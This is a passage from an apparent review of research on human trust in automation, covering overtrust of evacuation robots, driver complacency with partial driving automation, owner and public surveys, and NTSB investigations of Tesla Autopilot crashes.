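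Other studies of realistic tasks haven't settled the matter. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants, and found that the more automated ones improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, in both normal running and disruptions. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation.

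In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, which makes it doubtful that any general rule will predict how people perform in them. That may be too pessimistic, but so far the lumberjack effect has reasonable support in simple laboratory tasks, and there is very little evidence for or against it among trained crews doing their own jobs.

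### Following a robot that has just been wrong

People in these experiments may have missed failures because their attention was elsewhere. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, studied people who could easily see a machine's mistakes. Each participant first followed a robot in an ordinary task, and the robot guided half of them poorly. Minutes later the researchers staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and the robot indicated a way out. All 26 participants followed it. In smaller follow-up trials the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had come in.

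Only 13 people had seen the robot guide badly, but if all 13 followed it, the true rate of following in that setting is unlikely to be below about 79 percent, by the same kind of calculation that gives the rule of three.

It's less clear why they followed the robot. They may have assumed that researchers would not let them come to harm, taken the robot for an official part of the building's evacuation system, or not had time to think of an alternative. Georgia Tech, where the team worked, reported that people in earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Something about the staged emergency seems to have led people to follow the robot despite its mistakes.

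Members of the group have continued the work. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) put people in a simulated evacuation where the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself, which is useful unless the robot is wrong, in which case it is dangerous. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) reports that the earlier experiments left many factors unexplored, and describes a virtual-reality system for testing them, because live evacuations are hard to stage. Neither paper is an independent replication of the 2016 result.

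*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examines how people respond when a healthcare robot at home contradicts what they remember. Many participants were likely to follow the robot's recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

The paper interprets this as a tendency to overtrust, but a person can suspect a malfunction and still be right to follow the robot. Suppose that either the robot or her memory is wrong, but not both, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it's the robot. She is right to follow it if wrongly following it would be as harmful as wrongly ignoring it. The two mistakes may not be equally harmful if the robot is telling her to take a pill that she remembers taking an hour ago. To identify overtrust, researchers would need to know how reliable the robot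 and the person's memory were, and how harmful each mistake would be.

### How trust falls and recovers

In experiments in the early 1990s, Lee and Moray tracked how people's trust in automation changed over time. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps by hand or leave them to the automation. Trust fell when a fault appeared and then recovered over later runs, to some extent even when the fault remained. In Lee and Moray's model of the trust ratings, the level of trust after each run depended partly on its level before.

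A much simpler formula, with invented numbers, shows what inertia implies:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × latest experience

In a simple model of trust, a smooth run counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and each run moves a person's trust 30% of the way toward its outcome. A failure lowers her trust from 0.90 to 0.63, and the next four smooth runs raise it to 0.74, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.91. Her trust responds quickly to a failure, but because it also recovers within a few runs, it would look almost the same whether the machine failed once in 1,000 runs or once in 10,000.

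The same inertia helps explain first-failure effects. People tend to handle an automated system's first failure worst, after a long run without problems has led them to expect the system to work. Their trust then drops and they check more, which protects them if the next failure comes soon. But if it comes a year later, they may be almost as unprepared as they were the first time.

In Lee and Moray's experiments, people tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control. An operator who loses trust in the machine may therefore leave it on because she trusts herself even less, as could happen if her skills have faded.

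In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot working with people failed repeatedly by freezing, fumbling its grip or planning badly. People's trust in the robot depended strongly on the type of failure, and on whether the robot showed awareness that it had failed. Trust also depended on how much people had trusted the robot beforehand, as inertia would predict. A failure's position in the sequence had no detectable effect.

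Participants rated freezing as less severe than the other two failures, so their reactions depended on the kind of failure. Distinguishing between failures is sensible, but how bad a failure looks can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A machine's behaviour after an error may also change people's trust without changing the chance that it will repeat the error.

### Rare failures and short experiments

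Laboratory experiments help isolate causes because researchers can give two groups the same work, change only the automation, and introduce failures at known times.

Failures occur far too often in these experiments. A car that fails once in 50,000 miles, driven at an average of 40 miles per hour, fails once in 1,250 hours, so a participant would have to attend 2,500 half-hour sessions to encounter one failure. Researchers instead stage several failures in an afternoon, so they measure how people supervise a machine they know to be unreliable.

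Averaging across failures hides how often people miss the first one, which matters most. Suppose people miss the first failure 80 percent of the time and later ones 20 percent of the time. In an experiment with 20 failures per person, the average miss rate would be 23 percent. A driver who encounters one failure in several years would have a miss rate much closer to 80 percent.

Researchers can avoid this by planting a single failure per person, but then each person supplies only one observation. Estimating a miss rate near 50 percent to within ten percentage points would take almost 100 people for each version of the system. Recruiting that many people is hardest for studies of experts, which would be the most informative.

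Complacency may be more or less severe outside the laboratory than inside it. Many experiments scatter failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the machine fails. Someone who uses a real system for months can learn *when* it fails, and pay attention at roadworks or in heavy rain. Her own safety is also at stake, unlike that of a student at a desktop simulator. But months of use also give habits time to form and manual skills time to fade, which four half-hour sessions can't reproduce. The experiments show that people can stop noticing a machine's failures within about 20 minutes, but not how many failures the same people would miss after a year.

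## How drivers behave with partial automation on test tracks and roads

On a closed track, researchers can let a driver relax through a long, trouble-free drive in a real car and then stage a single dangerous event. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) did this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving.

### An obstacle after half an hour

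Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. An alert driver could have glimpsed the obstacle from a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

The researchers told 30 of the drivers only to supervise the car, and gave them no reminders. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds, although they weren't allowed to use their phones. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group, so none of them crashed.

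The car did not brake for the other 76 drivers. The dashboard warned them whenever they looked away too much. Sixteen had read a short manual about their duty to supervise, and 60 had taken a half-hour lesson which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road. The warnings eliminated very long looks away among the 16 who had read the manual. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle, five from the manual group and 16 from the lesson group. Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent.

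In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, ten never began to steer, seven never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

Almost all of the 21 said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. When the researchers asked why, several said it had kept its lane and distance so well. But the drive had included no obstacles until then, so it gave them no evidence of how the car would deal with one. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low functional specificity, because good lane-keeping raised their confidence in the car's ability to deal with obstacles, a separate function that it did not have.

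Pipkorn and colleagues also compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers with high trust, and none were among the 26 with low trust. High-trust drivers who steered did so later, typically 1.1 seconds before the obstacle compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 kilometres per hour. However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, so someone who had just hit a rubbish bag may have reported high trust to justify having done nothing.

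### Attention and expectation

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers were attending to the road but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Looking at a hazard therefore doesn't guarantee that a driver will deal with it, and a camera that checks where the driver is looking can't detect the mistake.

But attention still mattered. About 12 to 13 seconds before the obstacle, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road roughly 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the others. Eleven of the 21 who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved, or weren't sure whether they had. So wrong expectations may explain what drivers did in the last three seconds better than why some hadn't noticed the obstacle earlier.

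Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to whether they crashed. Among the 60 drivers who had taken the lesson, nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't. The sample is too small to rule out an effect in either direction, since the results are compatible with a hands-on rule cutting the crash rate by 16 percentage points or raising it by 29. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that hands on the wheel might help more in other emergencies, such as when a car suddenly steers the wrong way.

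Nobody in the experiment drove the route manually, so the results don't show how many of these people would have hit the bag in an ordinary car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* makes that comparison in a simulator. Drivers began to respond to hazards later with automation on than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision.

The danger on the test track was also rather artificial. Researchers sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some drivers remarked that hitting the target probably wouldn't have hurt them. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual had chosen not to intervene, and they might have chosen differently on a public road. On the other hand, these drivers had known the car for only half an hour, while an owner might have had years of smooth driving with it.

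### Comparing users' trust with engineers' ratings

The Volvo drivers misjudged one particular situation. To find out which situations people misjudge, researchers need a rating of the car's reliability in each one. In *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) got these ratings from three engineers who were developing a small driverless car for a Dutch university campus. The engineers rated how reliably it would handle nine urban situations, from 1 (the car should never be there) to 5 (there is nothing to worry about). Then 62 students and staff at another university approached the same situations in a driving simulator and rated, also from 1 to 5, how sure they were that the car could cope.

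| Situation | Users' median trust | Engineers' median rating | Users compared with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Junction with a crossing truck | 4 | 3 | Higher |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 | Higher |
| Obstacle, curve, another car, roundabout | 4 | 4 | No clear difference |

Users trusted the car too much at the junction and too little at the roadblock, a difference that would not have shown up in answers to a single question about the car in general. At the junction, most users thought the car would be safe, often because they assumed its sensors would detect the truck. The engineers were less confident of this. At the roadblock, users weren't sure what the car would do after detecting the barrier, and they trusted it less than the engineers did.

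This is one of the most direct measurements of a trust gap, but the standard of comparison is weak because it comes from three engineers who didn't always agree. The median and spread of their ratings for the roundabout imply scores of 1, 4 and 5, so one engineer thought the car should never be there and another thought it would cope perfectly. Given that disagreement, it means very little that users "matched" the median of 4.

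Nobody knew how reliable the car was either, because it wasn't ready for the road. If the engineers rated the car one point too high in every situation, the users would have been about right in the three situations where they look too cautious, and too trusting in the other six.

The simulator stopped before the car dealt with each situation, so users never saw whether it succeeded. Their general trust in automated vehicles still rose slightly over the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 on a 7-point scale, apparently because they experienced some uneventful driving before each situation.

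### How failures and warnings change trust

Two other simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 people, measured trust during a drive in a Level 3 car. Participants rated their trust on a 7-point scale after each of several automated overtaking manoeuvres. In the first experiment, the average rating rose from 4.9 to 5.7 among people whose car never malfunctioned. Their trust dipped temporarily when the car prompted them to take over because it had reached the limits of its design. For the other participants, the car also malfunctioned and stopped at the roadside, which lowered their trust from 5.7 to 5.1. One more successful overtaking manoeuvre brought it back to 5.7.

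The second experiment tested the effect of prior information. Before the drive, some people learned that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also practised the emergency stop. When the malfunction occurred, their trust hardly changed (5.75 to 5.67), while trust among unprepared people fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The information did not noticeably lower trust at the start, which should reassure manufacturers who worry that describing a system's faults will put people off. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

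It is also unclear whether steadier trust was better trust. A driver who already expects occasional failures has little reason to change her trust after one, but steady trust could also mean that she has stopped learning from failures. Researchers would have to compare her ratings with the car's actual failure rate to tell the difference. Steady ratings also don't guarantee good reactions. More than a quarter of the Volvo drivers hit the obstacle, even though they had a lesson on what their car could not do.

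Trust recovered in these experiments because the car went back to driving well. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely in each of four simulated drives. Among the 50 participants with usable sessions, trust in automated driving was lower at the end than at the beginning. Trust after each drive depended most on whether the car had shown a warning, and less on the amount of traffic. The car tailgated in the same way with or without the warning, but it's reasonable to trust a car more if it warns its driver to brake.

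### Four weeks on ordinary roads

None of these experiments shows what people do once a car is familiar and no researcher is sitting behind them. To study this, researchers fit cars with cameras and lend them to volunteers. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) did so in *Rinse and repeat*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The paper cites earlier road studies, including Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021), in which people using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car.

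In the IIHS study, 29 commuters from the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers analysed about 8,600 miles of driving on motorways and similar roads. They recorded how often drivers turned their eyes and hands to other tasks, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming, but did not measure how long glances lasted. Volvo changed the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

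| Group | Weeks 1–2, by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

*Share of driving time that drivers spent on other visual and manual activities.*

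Groups A and B started out cautiously. In the first fortnight they did this less with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand, but in the second fortnight they did it more than three times as much as before. This looks like complacency growing with experience.

The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight. Its 24.7 percent therefore amounts to about nine minutes of activity. Nearly all of that was eating, drinking, grooming or handling objects, and a few long meals could account for much of it. The increase in group B was statistically significant, but the odds could plausibly have risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to almost 16. In group A, the overall increase was not quite significant.

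Group C supplied most of the Pilot Assist driving, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. It is hard to say why they differed from the other groups, because they had newer software, drove more than twice as much, and had training that emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that they may have relaxed sooner because they drove so much on roads where the system performs well. This would fit what happened on the Volvo test track, where half an hour was enough for drivers to relax.

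The results for hands on the wheel varied even more. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier analysis of the first ten drivers. In it, Reagan says that once they were used to Pilot Assist, they were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off for 6.2 percent of its Pilot Assist time in the second fortnight, or less than four minutes in total. Group B never did so in that fortnight, and group C did so 2 percent of the time.

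Drivers also adapt to how the car checks their attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Many of them soon learned the timing of Autopilot's attention reminders. A driver who nudges the wheel just in time passes the car's check, but may not be watching the road any more closely.

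### From looking away to causing harm

Pilot Assist may have caused the extra distraction in the Boston study, but the study can't show that it did, because drivers chose when to switch it on. If a driver turns on Pilot Assist before eating a sandwich, the recordings will show more eating with automation on, even if she would have eaten it anyway. In that case, the automation might make eating while driving safer. A study could separate these explanations by making the system available on randomly chosen trips, then comparing all the driving on those trips with all the driving on the others.

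More distraction also doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, because looking away is dangerous only if something happens that the driver needed to see. If a driver spends twice as long on other things but does them only when a hazard is half as likely as usual, her chance of being distracted when a hazard appears stays the same. People can partly do this by waiting for an empty stretch of road. They can't do it for hazards that give no warning, such as a stopped car hidden behind the vehicle in front, and those are the hazards that most require the driver of a partly automated car to step in.

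The Boston study could not have measured crashes either. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for about 32 hours, or roughly 2,000 miles. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 50,000 miles, there is about a 96 percent chance that none will occur in that distance. Studies of distraction suggest that drivers may be missing a larger share of such errors, but they do not measure how often the errors occur.

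The volunteers may not be typical. They knew cameras were filming them, which probably made them more careful, and they were driving a borrowed car. All had at least some college education, and most had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The recordings date from 2016 to 2019. Newer hands-free systems require less contact with the steering wheel and often monitor the driver's eyes instead, so drivers could be more or less distracted with them.

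NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a driver using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, who repeatedly looked away from the road before hitting a stationary car. Crash investigators study such glances because a crash followed, whereas cameras in volunteers' cars mostly record glances that were not followed by a crash. Neither kind of record is enough on its own to estimate the risk of a glance, because that requires knowing how often drivers look away in the same way with and without crashing.

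## What surveys and interviews show about feeling safe

A camera can record that a driver looked away from the road, but researchers have to ask her whether she thought it was safe.

### Owners who let the car drive itself

In 2021, IIHS surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. All three are Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road. But *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports that many were comfortable letting the car drive without watching: 53 percent of those with Super Cruise and 42 percent of those with Autopilot, though only 12 percent of those with ProPILOT Assist. Most of those who were comfortable had free-flowing motorway traffic in mind.

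The survey also asked which activities were safe with the system on, and which were safe with it off.

| Share who called the activity safe | Super Cruise, on / off | ProPILOT Assist, on / off | Autopilot, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 76% / 9% | 27% / 5% | 36% / 4% |
| Watching videos | 17% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 16% / 3% |
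| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 52% / 1% | 8% / 3% | 29% / 2% |

Some of these answers are reasonable. The 52 percent who called hands-free driving safe were describing something Super Cruise allows under certain conditions, but it does not allow texting.

Bad experiences don't explain the differences between the groups. Among Autopilot users, 48 percent said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to step in, compared with 25 percent of Super Cruise users and 23 percent of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users reported these surprises at almost the same rate, yet they were the furthest apart on not watching the road.

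The systems' design could explain the difference in owners' answers. ProPILOT Assist keeps working while the driver steers, which keeps the driver involved. Advertising could also explain it. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) describes Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. But Super Cruise owners were also older, and Autopilot owners were younger and more often men. In addition, 90 percent of Super Cruise owners answered by telephone, compared with a third of Autopilot owners, and people may admit less to a stranger on the phone than on a web form. The survey can't separate the effects of design, advertising, owner demographics and interview method.

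Mueller and colleagues also left out most of the people who distrust these systems by screening out 256 people whose cars had one but who never or almost never used it. They didn't ask these people why they avoided the system, though some may have been giving up a useful aid.

### What a name can do

*What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of a system's name. In a telephone survey, 2,005 American drivers each answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random, without hearing the brand or a description. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six percent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared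 with 3 percent for the others.

The drivers were randomly assigned which name they heard, so differences between Tesla buyers and other drivers can't explain the result. Tesla's reputation might explain it, because many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot before the call. The effect may therefore come partly from news stories and online videos rather than from the name itself.

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) studied 90 drivers who were new to partial automation. They all learned about the same system, Super Cruise, under one of two invented names. Half heard it called "AutonoDrive" in training that stressed its abilities and convenience. The others heard it called "DriveAssist" in training that stressed its limits and their own responsibility. Both versions of the training were accurate and stated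 which hazards the car could not detect.

The AutonoDrive group was still more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road. On a 31-mile motorway drive, its members kept their hands off the wheel for longer, and more of them took at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't show how much the name contributed. But unlike Teoh's survey, it could connect what people hear about a system to what they do in the car.

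### Feeling safe and trusting the car

For *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology asked drivers how safe they felt using partial automation and how much they trusted their cars. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers averaged 4.22 for feeling safe most of the time and 4.41 for trusting the car to keep its speed and distance. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers and found a strong link between perceived safety and trust (β = 0.69). If one driver feels safer than another by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), the model predicts that she will trust the car more by 0.69 standard deviations, other things in the model being equal.

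The researchers built their model on the assumption that feeling safe makes people trust the car, so the result doesn't show that it does. Other teams have built models that assume the reverse. Part of the link may also come from asking people similar questions in one sitting. Nor does β measure whether drivers' sense of safety matches their actual safety, since it could be just as high if every driver felt far safer than she was.

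The averages are high partly because of who answered. The team recruited through Tesla owners' clubs and forums, at Tesla charging stations, on social media and among the staff of Toyota, which co-funded the work. Among these respondents, expected benefits predicted use of the automation more strongly than trust did, so a driver may switch the system on because it makes her commute easier, without thinking much about whether it is safe.

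### Drivers who felt safe when the car got it wrong

Tesla's early test version of Full Self-Driving, FSD Beta, extended automated driving from motorways to city streets. Tesla warned users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Most of the drivers had both Autopilot and FSD Beta. Twenty-two described relying too much on Autopilot, but none described doing so with FSD Beta. Seventy-three said that Autopilot reduced their workload, while 25 said that FSD Beta increased it.

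This is consistent with the idea that frequent, visible faults keep people alert. However, the drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average and FSD Beta for only eight, so some may have become less alert with FSD Beta later. They were also an unusual group, since 91 percent were men, the team recruited them through online Tesla communities, and Tesla had given early access to drivers with high safety scores.

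Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, went back to 99 of the interviews. They searched for passages in which a driver described braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping in lane, and also used a word such as "safe", "comfort" or "trust". Then they judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Among the passages where it had, 41 described feeling safe and none unsafe. Among those where it had not, 37 described feeling unsafe, but 13 described feeling safe.

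Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. One nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Actual safety depends on the supervising driver as well as the car, so this driver may have been right to feel safe even though the car braked badly. How safe the driver really was depends on the chance of reacting in time, which 28 percent of the drivers on Volvo's test track failed to do.

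Others thought the car made better decisions than they did. One described it moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be, ten seconds later. It is reasonable to be impressed by that, but a driver who starts to assume every odd manoeuvre is clever will stop learning from the ones that are mistakes, and her trust will no longer fall when the car performs worse.

Thirteen passages is a small sample, and the search also counted words such as "happy" and "relax" as signs of feeling safe, so some of these drivers may have meant only that the ride was pleasant. When the car mishandled a dangerous situation, drivers always described feeling unsafe.

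### Road users and specialists

In July 2026 Economist Enterprise published a survey of road safety in ten car-producing countries. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for it. The survey covered over 5,000 road users and over 1,000 transport specialists, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). Industrial Automation India's *Nine in ten people feel safe on the road* (2026) reports that nine in ten road users felt safe in their daily travel, and 45 percent of specialists agreed. In Brazil, China and India, 94 percent of road users felt safe and 18 percent of specialists agreed, although those countries together average 16.2 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, about double the study average.

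Economist Enterprise presents this as the public feeling safer than it is. That may be true, but both groups could be right, because a commuter can reasonably call her trip safe while a transport official calls the yearly death toll a disaster. A rate of 16.2 per 100,000 means that about one person in 6,200 dies on the roads each year. For someone who makes two trips a day, that is roughly one death in 4.5 million trips.

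The wording of the question matters too. In the same year, an Ipsos (2026) poll in 31 countries found that 55 percent of people were worried about road safety in their area. The countries differ, but many people probably feel safe on their own journeys and still worry about the roads around them.

The road users answered questions about everyday travel, not automation. Among the specialists, 65 percent thought that advertising may overstate what driver assistance can do, and 30 percent named misuse or misunderstanding of these systems as the leading cause of safety problems. Claims Journal's headline described this as the biggest risk to road safety, although 70 percent of the specialists did not choose it. These are opinions, and crash counts could show them to be wrong.

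### Fear of driverless cars

A passenger who refuses a safe driverless car trusts it too little. Ipsos found that 36 percent of people said they would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36 percent said they would not. In the Asia-Pacific region 45 percent would feel safe, while in Europe 49 percent would feel unsafe. S&P Global Mobility (2025) found trust rising gradually among nearly 8,000 people in eight countries, but it surveyed people who intended to buy a new car, who may be keener on technology than the general public.

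Polls like these can't identify undertrust because they don't specify how safe the self-driving car is. Studies that state the risk come closer. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for equal numbers of people to tolerate them. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

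Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 people to find out why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. One reason was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement even when it is better than a person's. Another was that most people think they drive better than average. If a driver believes she is five times less likely to crash than the average driver, a car twice as safe as average seems less safe to her than driving herself. Both tendencies proved hard to change.

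She might be partly right. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so someone who is always sober and rested should do better. But a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi should compare the car with the taxi driver, not with her own driving.

### Whether a ride changes minds

Experience tends to make people more confident in automated vehicles. In the simulator study by Walker and colleagues, general trust in these vehicles rose slightly over one session, and a driver in the FSD Beta interviews described growing more comfortable with use. Neither study involved passengers in a working driverless taxi. People who choose to take one are probably less afraid already, so comparing riders with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of experience. Researchers could test this fairly by offering free rides to people chosen at random and then surveying everyone who was offered one,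 including those who declined.

A ride can correct some mistaken fears, such as the fear that the car will lurch or get lost. But one safe trip provides almost no evidence about crashes, so a rider who concludes from it that the car is safer than a human driver lacks good evidence for that belief, even if it is true. Experience doesn't reliably correct misplaced confidence either. In the AAA Foundation experiment, many of the differences in confidence between the two groups remained after the drive, and some grew.

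### Is caution simply reasonable?

Fear of driverless cars may be reasonable. Showing that a fleet causes no more deaths than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which a new company won't have done. A software fault, unlike a bad driver, can also affect every car in a fleet at once. Many people seem to reason this way. Poland Insight's *Europeans Believe Autonomous Vehicles Can Improve Safety* reports that European drivers in an Allianz survey expected safety benefits but did not yet see the technology as fully proven.

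Missing evidence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues told their respondents how high the risk was, and people still demanded more of the machine, though some may not have believed the numbers. Airliners are stronger evidence that something else is involved. Wynns (2024), who has studied how safe passengers feel with human pilots and autopilots, concludes that trust in autopilots remains elusive after more than 90 years of use. In a British survey by DG Cities, *What makes a self-driving vehicle feel safe*, only about half of respondents thought that yearly software checks or independent audits would increase trust.

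Waiting for safer cars can also lead to more deaths. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on a set of journeys and that driverless cars would cause 50. If people wait five years for a car that is five times as safe as a human driver, 250 more people die than if they had switched at once. This estimate depends on knowing that the first car really is twice as safe, which cautious people doubt.

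Caution is reasonable toward a system with a short record, and becomes less so as a safe record grows. Waymo's cars already have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, so someone who fears them as much as an untested rival's cars shows poor resolution: their trust doesn't reflect the difference in evidence between the two.

### What people can't report about themselves

Drivers can't report lapses they don't notice. The Delft respondents rated themselves 4.42 out of 5 on average for always knowing when their car was in partially automated mode. But a driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering would answer the same way as one who is right, so a questionnaire can't detect mode confusion while it lasts. The respondents also said that they monitored the car most of the time (4.34). They may have believed this, but people don't time their own glances, and all 30 of the Volvo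 drivers who got no reminders looked away for more than two seconds at least once.

People also contradict themselves. In the IIHS owner survey, 38 percent of Super Cruise users said they at least sometimes brushed their hair, put on makeup or did other grooming with the system on, and 9 percent said they did so with it off. So at least 29 percent must groom more with the system on. But when asked directly what they did more often with it on, only 11 percent chose grooming.

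Even an honest and accurate attitude may not predict what someone does. With Autopilot on, 44 percent of owners texted at least sometimes, but only 32 percent called texting safe, so at least 12 percent texted without having called it safe. With the system off, 18 percent texted and 3 percent called it safe. Drivers who believe texting is dangerous can still do it when a message seems urgent, and correcting beliefs about safety wouldn't stop them.

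Some drivers recognize that they over-trust automation. The title of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's (2024) *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* comes from a driver who admitted to using the system "too liberally". Such admissions are useful, but they don't show how often a driver looks away or how late the driver will next intervene. Suryana and colleagues recommend comparing drivers' reports with data that their cars record.

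## What investigations of Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise crashes found

After a serious crash, investigators can compare the driver's account with the car's data, which often include the speed, whether the driver braked and, in some newer cars, where the driver was looking. Two US agencies have conducted most of these investigations of partly automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a manufacturer to recall defective cars.

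### Four Tesla crashes, 2016 to 2019

In May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, and its driver died. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency brakes activated, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver didn't brake or steer either. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, always just after an alert.

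The board concluded that the truck driver should have given way, and that the car's driver failed to react because of inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* described the same lack of response from the car or its driver, but NHTSA was initially more lenient and closed that investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

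The next driver survived and talked to investigators. In January 2018 he was using Autopilot in a carpool lane in Culver City, California, following a large vehicle at about 21 miles per hour. When that vehicle moved right to avoid a parked fire truck, the Tesla no longer recognised any vehicle ahead and sped up towards the 80 miles per hour its driver had set. It detected the fire truck 0.49 seconds before hitting it at 31 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt.

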